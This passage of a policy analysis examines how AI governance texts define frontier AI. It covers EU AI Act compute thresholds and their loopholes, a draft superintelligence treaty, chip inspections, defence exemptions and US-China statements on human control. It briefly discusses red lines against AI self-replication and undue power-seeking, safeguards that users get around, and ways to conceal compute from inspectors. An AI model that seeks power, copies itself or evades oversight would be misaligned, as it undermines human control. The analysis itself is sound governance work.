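If training stops after 8 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The longer run exceeds that threshold.

The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would make both results five times larger and put both runs over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, a developer can count the operations in each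 training step, which in practice means counting only active parameters.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

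Either way, the result is an estimate, and the European Commission accepts it if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that reports 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith may have used as many as 1.25 × 10^25.

### The European threshold in 2026

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they may still train models of any size. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

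The threshold is therefore a presumption, and the definition itself is based on capability. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification, and the Commission can classify a model below it using criteria in the Act's Annex 13, such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data. The chemical schedules are similar in that they guide inspections, while a different test determines what counts as a weapon.

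The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The amendments did not change this threshold, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* confirms. They postponed many of the Act's other rules but not those for general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the general-purpose model rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

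The threshold may soon change. The Act's preamble describes it as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of capability (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. However, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

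Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had already called the threshold outdated and asked the EU to raise it. Companies that train large models have an interest in a higher threshold because it would free some of their models from the extra duties. But the lobby's argument is also a fair reading of the Act, since a definition tied to the most advanced models needs a higher threshold as those models grow.

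### What the count leaves out

Distillation is a way to train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP training a model with 500 billion active parameters and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of text. The company then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text. Training the smaller model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 10^24 more, which counts if the text is not public. The total is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold of 10^25, although training the larger model took ten times the threshold.

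A practical reason for this rule is that a developer that distils a rival's model usually can't know how much compute the rival used. The guidelines also leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of helper models that score a model's answers. Each omission makes the estimate easier to produce, but together they give a developer near the compute threshold some freedom over what to report.

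Training compute also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses after its release. The 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it uses a million tokens on a hard problem instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute and may solve problems it would otherwise fail. Its training total remains 9.6 × 10^24 operations, because the Act counts only compute used to improve the model before deployment.

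Compute thresholds can also exempt companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and remain below the threshold.

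As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same level of ability while staying below a fixed compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years. A single advance can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

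People who agree that a training-compute threshold is outdated can want opposite changes. A threshold meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced has to rise as companies train larger ones, while a threshold meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. "Frontier AI" can have either meaning, so a treaty that used the term without choosing between them would leave the parties to argue over whether to raise or lower the threshold.

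### Two definitions of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

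A note beside the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". As a treaty definition, this would have the same weakness as China's five characteristics. It would exclude a model that was better than any expert at breaking into computers and designing viruses but worse than most people at several other tasks. The word "essentially" allows some failures, but nobody has settled how many. It would be unfair to judge the organizers' wording as treaty drafting, because they wrote a short text that very different people could sign. A government could still adopt the same words because they exclude every model it has.

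Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition depends on how dangerous an AI is, so it would cover a model that could kill everyone even if it performed poorly at other tasks.

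No one could safely test for that ability, because a model would have to exist before it could pass the test, and one that failed might only have been tested badly. The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that any developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The general purpose criterion for chemicals works similarly, and in both cases an accusing state does not have to prove a hostile or reckless intention.

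The draft's definition of AI is also very broad, covering any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that it may need refining to exclude spellcheckers. They did not limit it to today's methods because researchers could then look for methods the treaty did not mention. Since the definition excludes so little, the numerical limits determine which activities the treaty restricts.

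### The draft treaty's limits

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They use compute as a substitute and set several limits:

- A party may not allow any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- It may not allow more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model.
- It must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and obtain approval.
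- It must place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility.

The limit on further training exists because companies have already released the parameters of many powerful models. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it might stop people from improving them much. The same limit would stop a company from using 9 × 10^24 FLOP to further train another developer's model, which the European rule on modifications does not always cover.

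A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin in case training becomes more efficient. The draft would therefore deliberately prohibit new training runs at a scale that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

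Other proposals set the line much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. One of the four is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which Koopmanschap co-wrote and which calls its system of controls a "Compute Pause Button". Two others, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP but require a licence above 10^25. The table shows how the limits apply to new training runs of the two sizes in the earlier example.

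| Text | Run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed, no presumption of systemic risk | Allowed, with a presumption of systemic risk |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Below the limit | Prohibited |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | Below the licensing line | Licence required |

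The training compute limits in the strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because people disagree about the point at which AI becomes dangerous, which no one has been able to measure.

### Who would test a model, and when

Under the AI Act, developers evaluate their own models, and the Commission can run its own evaluations or act on an alert from a panel of scientists. These checks mostly happen after a model has been trained. That timing works for a law about selling models safely, because a regulator can still order changes or a recall, but it is poorly suited to a ban on superintelligence, because the banned system would exist before anyone had tested it.

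The *Statement on Superintelligence* names no one to carry out tests, judge the scientific consensus or measure public support. In the draft treaty, a new international office called the Coalition Technical Body would review the code and data for each training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The office could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

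Testing a model during its training run is a sensible compromise between guessing its capabilities in advance and discovering them too late. But as with drones on a test range, evaluators learn only what they managed to make the model do, and better instructions or tools might bring out more. A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold also has little reason to look hard for abilities that would put its model above the threshold. An outside tester would be more trustworthy, but would need access to the company's most valuable secrets.

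Who can change the limits matters as much as where they are first set. In the draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body could also authorize exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as training for self-driving cars, subject to the same vetoes. By joining, every other party would accept a definition that those two governments could revise without its consent.

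### Red lines on uses and behaviour

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. Governments had announced no such agreement by early December. According to SpaceDaily, the organizers' examples of red lines included letting AI command nuclear arsenals or any lethal autonomous weapon, and using it for mass surveillance, social scoring or impersonating people. A treaty that adopted the line on weapons would raise the same dispute as the Geneva talks over what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

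*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A ban on a use restricts the people who deploy a system, though the system may still be able to do what is banned. A ban on a behaviour requires developers to build a system that will not do it even when a user asks. The first kind of ban relies on a use-based definition, while the second is closer to a capability-based one because a developer would have to show what the system can and can't be made to do.

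A set of red lines for AI can restrict capability in one place and conduct in another. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of Chinese and Western scientists, proposes that AI systems should not "be able to copy or improve" themselves unless a person explicitly approves and helps. "Able to" makes this a rule about capability, so a system could break it without ever copying itself. The statement's red line on power restricts conduct, forbidding a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

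The exception for human approval could also become very broad. If an AI system designs its successor and an engineer approves the plan with one click, the company can say that a human agreed and helped. The officer who approves 200 targets at once raises the same question of how much a person has to do for a decision to count as human.

"Unduly" is even harder to define. The OECD essay suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition is easier to test, but read literally it would cover an AI assistant that installs a useful program or rents more computing time for a legitimate task. The essay describes self-replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

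The essay would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the red lines, as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that an accident is extremely unlikely. It concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot do so, because nobody fully understands how the models work and users keep finding ways around their safeguards. A behavioural red line, if applied strictly, would therefore prohibit most general-purpose models, including those far below any compute threshold. A government that agreed to it would face strong pressure to accept weaker proof.

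### Whom each line would bind first

Compute is very unevenly distributed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips and would reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI put the site at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Koopmanschap and Barten, also using Epoch AI data, attribute only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to Chinese owners.

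If each site used all its chips for a single training run at half their top speed, Horinger would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and Colossus 2 in a few hours, so a ban at that level would bind both countries immediately. Reaching 10^27 would take Colossus 2 about 20 days and Horinger more than nine months, so a ban at that level would probably bind American companies first. This is an inference from the size of the sites, since companies rarely publish what they train. A Chinese developer could also reach 10^27 sooner by combining several sites or renting chips abroad.

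The gap in AI computing power between the United States and China will probably last for some years. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. American chip exports could narrow the gap faster than Chinese production could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

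A cap on training would reduce this American advantage, because extra chips are less useful if no one may use them for a larger run. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. Under their draft, chip sales between parties would normally be approved, which would undo much of current American export policy. But sales of chip-making equipment would need the Executive Council's consent, so the United States could keep China from closing the gap in manufacturing.

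A ban on superintelligence alone might also affect American companies first, because several of the leading ones openly aim to build it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. If that is right, China could sign such a ban without giving up its current plans. But not all Chinese companies share the government's priorities, and DeepSeek, for example, has named general intelligence as its goal. The ban would also need a clearer term than the statement's, since the US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

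Red lines on use would restrict governments more than AI laboratories. A ban on mass surveillance or social scoring would probably restrict China among the first, given the scale of its camera networks, although American and European agencies would also want "mass" defined. In 2021 UNESCO's members, including China, adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for prohibiting both practices. Mass surveillance has continued, which suggests that governments can accept a broad red line on use when they expect to interpret it themselves. A red line on nuclear command would bind only the nine states with nuclear weapons, and would change little for them if they already intended to keep people in charge.

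The AI Act's threshold applies equally to all companies that offer a large model in Europe, including European ones. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, so foreign firms do most of the extra work. The threshold could therefore look self-interested, although it would also hamper European companies if they caught up.

### Chip registers and data-centre inspections

A compute limit is easier to verify than a ban on a drone's searching mode, because chips are physical objects, a training run needs many of them at once, and only a few companies can make the best ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore record new chips at the factory and follow them to a declared data centre.

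The draft treaty would give each party 120 days to gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and number. Each party would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing. The limit of 16 H100s outside these facilities follows from the training limits. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In the fastest arithmetic format commonly used for training, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 if run at half their peak speed.

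Existing chips that an owner fails to declare are the hardest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can usually identify a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each facility would need to reach three proposed limits, assuming that H100s run at half of 989 trillion operations a second.

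| Number of H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to hide | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |

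The limit therefore determines how much inspectors have to find. They could enforce a ban at 10^27 by concentrating on the largest sites. At 10^24, a party could break the ban in less than a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. A low limit gives more protection if inspectors can enforce it, but it is much harder to enforce.

These figures also assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller firms that investigators could identify, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. The estimate that sites with as few as 10,000 H100s can be detected is based on a single analysis of public information,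 and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the US government can't know how China uses its chips without information about the customers. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results, or measure a facility's power use and network traffic. Chips that report their own activity would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to make them secure against a hostile state. Until then, their treaty would need inspectors with continuous physical access, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security acute. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off, since it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to confirm what it is computing.

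Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or whether people could train dangerous models on gaming hardware or on chips spread across many sites. Both questions become more important as training requires less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP now would take 10^25 in a little over four years, and 10,000 chips could then produce it in 23 days.

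The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods to slow that trend. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. They propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These methods provide much weaker evidence than a register of chips, because a few researchers can develop a better training method with small experiments and keep the results secret.

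## Defence exemptions and the undefined term "human control"

If an agreement limits training compute but exempts defence, an army can train a model of any size without violating it, and inspectors who find 10,000 chips on a military base have no right to ask what the chips are for. Governments have written such exemptions into several agreements on AI. Where they have agreed to discuss military AI, they have relied on the phrase "human control", which each government can interpret for itself.

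### The exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act contains three exclusions:

- The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it leaves untouched the member states' powers over national security.
- It does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or that anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market if people in the EU use only their output, and only for those purposes.

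Each exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so a private contractor that analyses intercepted calls for an intelligence service is exempt, as is the service itself.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under the Act's preamble, the Act covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as military systems that someone uses, even temporarily, for policing or humanitarian work. For example, the Act does not apply to target-recommendation software that a company sells to an army, but it does apply if a police force buys the same software to pick out suspects in a crowd. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry keeps its duties as a developer, although the ministry's own use is exempt.

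The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the types and quantities of toxic chemicals a state may hold for permitted purposes, but the AI Act places no comparable limit on a government that claims a national security purpose.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only military systems. The member states' governments added an exemption for national security in December 2022, but the European Parliament left it out of its June 2023 version. In 2025, the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported, based on minutes of closed meetings, that France had pressed hard for the wider exemption.

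The preamble gives separate legal reasons for the national security and military exemptions. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty. For military systems, the preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework, particularly for the use of lethal force.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by saying a measure protects national security. The treaty therefore did not clearly require such a wide exemption, and the governments chose it. The second reason is sound for humanitarian law, but states have not yet agreed any binding international rules specific to military AI.

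### Two exemptions in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently.

Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption rests on the understanding that the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. Under paragraph 4, matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, and no such conditions are attached.

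A government can decline to apply the convention when its intelligence service uses face recognition at a protest, but it has accepted that human rights law still governs the operation. The convention does not cover an army's use of the same software to find targets, although other treaties may.

The defence exemption comes from the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, which puts national defence outside the organization's work. The treaty's drafters repeated the statute's wording. No such rule covers national security, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly decides cases about secret surveillance. The negotiating governments broadly wanted a national security exemption anyway, over the objections of human rights groups.

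### The UN's non-military remit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only the non-military domain. The United States had used the same limit in the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, in March 2024, and China used it in a July 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI.

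The usual argument for this division is that weapons belong in disarmament forums because military experts attend them. But the Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, and armies also use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations. In December 2024, on a proposal from the Netherlands and South Korea, the UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI, starting with a request for governments' views.

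The division is also artificial for general-purpose models. The panel can report that a model finds software flaws faster than human experts, but its remit does not cover what an army's hackers could achieve with the same model.

### Three standards of human control

The talks on autonomous weapons cannot exempt defence, because weapons are their subject. A government that wants to protect its weapons programmes can instead accept a duty of human control but keep "control" undefined.

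The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks. It later listed what such control requires:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the technology, the intended outcome and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene
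- someone who is accountable for the result

These elements partly define the phrase, but each leaves open how much is enough. For example, an operator who last saw a target two hours before a strike had accurate information at the time of the sighting, but lawyers could disagree about whether it was still good enough when the strike took place.

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "human control". In a 2018 paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. On this view, people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. That is a defensible account of command, since a captain cannot approve every shot of a gun that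 must react within seconds. But the Pentagon decides for itself what level is appropriate, so outsiders have no fixed standard to judge it by.

Paragraph 36 of the Group's July 2026 draft combined the two nouns, requiring human "judgement and control". Earlier drafts had added "context-appropriate", an adjective as flexible as the American one. According to the ICRC, the paragraph's four sub-paragraphs gave practical guidance on how to exercise control, and this detail "must not be lost". The ICRC also thought that control would be meaningful only if armed forces tested weapons in realistic, changing conditions and could adequately predict how the weapons would select and engage targets.

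On the last day, Türkiye said that these provisions do not require constant direct control of a weapon and "do not establish new legal standards" beyond humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate added that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorized.

Much of this is reasonable, since hardly any government thinks that a person must steer a missile all the way to its target. But the statement about mission parameters could permit much more, because a commander can also authorize a weapon in advance to find and attack radars in a certain district. The delegate also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which would matter to a country with a growing drone industry.

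### A broad definition with a loose standard

The table applies the three standards to weapons that the 2026 working characterization covers. It assumes that each weapon is choosing its own targets.

| Weapon | Meaningful control over each attack | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Judgement and control", as Türkiye reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on its automatic setting | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
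| Radar-hunting munition that searches a district for hours | Probably not | Yes, if officials approve it | Probably |
| Sentry gun that fires alone at anyone who enters a zone | No | Arguable | Arguable |

A government that expects all its weapons to meet the standard loses little by accepting a very broad definition, as the Pentagon did in its directive. This may partly explain how the Group reached consensus on capability wording that several members had opposed a few days earlier. The exclusion for weapons whose targets people have chosen gives such a government further protection.

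The same definition would restrict much more if the treaty attached fixed limits to it. The ICRC proposed two. The first was a ban it has long sought on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out the sentry gun in the table however "control" was defined. The second would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other targets can change status. An army might use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to its owner before the strike. The Group's December 2025 draft included this second limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

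Both proposals rely less on an undefined word. They would also have required some governments to give up weapons or options, which "judgement and control" does not obviously do.

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

Outside the Geneva talks, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes this from the White House's statement, and China's account of the meeting contained the same commitment.

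The sentence took "a year of grinding diplomacy" to agree, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. China had resisted making a public declaration and had reportedly been unwilling for months to discuss nuclear arms at all, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The United States had less to concede, because a presidential memorandum of October 2024 had already forbidden using AI to bypass its launch procedures.

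Neither country had to change its plans under the agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was not prompted by fear that either side was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and called it "a good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

The understanding covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system may still watch for incoming missiles, estimate whether a warning is real and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and no other source of information would formally control the decision but depend almost entirely on the system. Even so, both governments understand the sentence to mean at least that no computer may launch a nuclear weapon by itself.

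### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Agreement on conventional weapons has been harder to reach. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. At the summit, the Chinese delegation promoted its own concept of "human-centered" military AI. Three months later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

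They met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called "SI", for "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
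- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, including a ship's gun firing at a missile. The second covers only major actions but would forbid autonomy in them. The third would allow an autonomous swarm to choose all its own targets as long as an officer ordered the launch. It would forbid practically nothing that armies do now, since almost every military operation begins with someone's order.

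"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that American forces had used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier war, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses data and recommends operations. A person who accepts a recommendation is involved, however little time they have to examine it.

The word "autonomous" would not settle the matter either, because China tends to use what Breaking Defense calls a "uniquely narrow" definition and the Pentagon uses a broad one. Both governments could agree that AI must not be autonomous in major military actions and still keep every weapon they own. China could say its weapons are not autonomous, and the United States could say the actions in which it uses its own are not major.

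No written text resolves these differences. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China had used the same phrase in 2022 to describe acceptable autonomous weapons, including highly autonomous ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

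Without a text, other governments can't tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted any of them as worded. Bessent may have been summarizing a clearer conversation, and a television interview is a poor source for exact wording.

### "Super Intelligence" in joint texts

The American and Chinese governments also use different names for the technology. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each published a list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the Chinese one.

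| Subject | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits "related to SI" | To discuss the risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| New communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |

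The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". None of the eight points on the Chinese list mentions this.

Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official American term for AI on 29 September, in an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) reports that the order tells the executive branch to use the new term and states that it "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old one in any applicable setting. The order defines Super Intelligence by referring to the existing legal definition of AI, which the law firm Arnold & Porter confirmed in November had not changed. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the President's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition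 for Congress.

American law generally uses a 2020 definition of AI that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it includes spam filters. AI developers, however, typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

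A joint text that used "SI" without defining it could therefore cover almost all software that learns or nothing that exists. Suppose the United States and China agreed that "SI shall not conduct major military operations". While relations were good, both might apply the sentence to all military AI. In a crisis, either could argue that its drones run on ordinary AI and that nobody has built a superintelligence, so the sentence does not yet restrict anything. The other would reply that the American order equates "SI" with "AI", but China never adopted that order, and a later president could repeal it.

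American diplomats could also reject a ban on superintelligence as absurd, because the term as officially used would cover every AI system. This would let them avoid discussing the systems the ban's supporters have in mind.

The parties could fix this by defining "SI" and "AI" in the agreement as the same class of system, and then use either name. International law also presumes that a term means the same thing in every official language of a treaty, which would help if the Chinese version used the ordinary word for AI. But that presumption applies to treaties, not to separate lists of results, which have no common text to interpret.

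Nothing suggests that the White House chose the name to change the scope of any agreement. Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The confusion is a side effect, although a government could exploit it later.

### Ambiguity as a first step

Diplomats sometimes deliberately leave a phrase unclear because neither side will accept the other's meaning. The United States and China did this when they established diplomatic relations in January 1979. In the English text of their communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses a verb that usually means "recognize". Each government has relied on its own version, and they have maintained relations for more than four decades without resolving their disagreement about Taiwan.

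Supporters of modest statements on AI can argue that the first text matters less than the contact it creates between governments. CNAS wanted measures that would prevent accidents without unrealistically constraining military innovation, and governments will sign such measures sooner than strict ones. Some of these measures, such as communication channels, also work without precise definitions. If one country's AI agent disrupts another's power grid, officials can use the channel without agreeing on whether the event was an "SI incident" or an "AI incident".

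Vague wording has become more specific before. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed guiding principles under which humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Seven years later, the Group had a text with a characterization, prohibitions and a paragraph of measures on human control. The principles gave delegations agreed language to build on, though they did not cause all of this progress.

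In 2024 the United States and China had a written commitment to human control over one kind of decision. In 2026 they had an oral report about human involvement in many kinds. The report covers more decisions, but involvement is a weaker standard than control, and an oral report is poorer evidence of an agreement than a written commitment. A vague term can also last a long time once states have accepted it. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 29 years to narrow the term "law enforcement" at all.

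Ambiguity is most dangerous when each side acts on its own interpretation and expects the other to share it. Suppose a Chinese officer launches a swarm of autonomous weapons that picks out and sinks an American ship. Washington might say that no human chose the ship, and Beijing could answer that a human ordered the launch, as the agreement required. Each would accuse the other of bad faith, in the kind of crisis they had hoped the agreement would keep from escalating.

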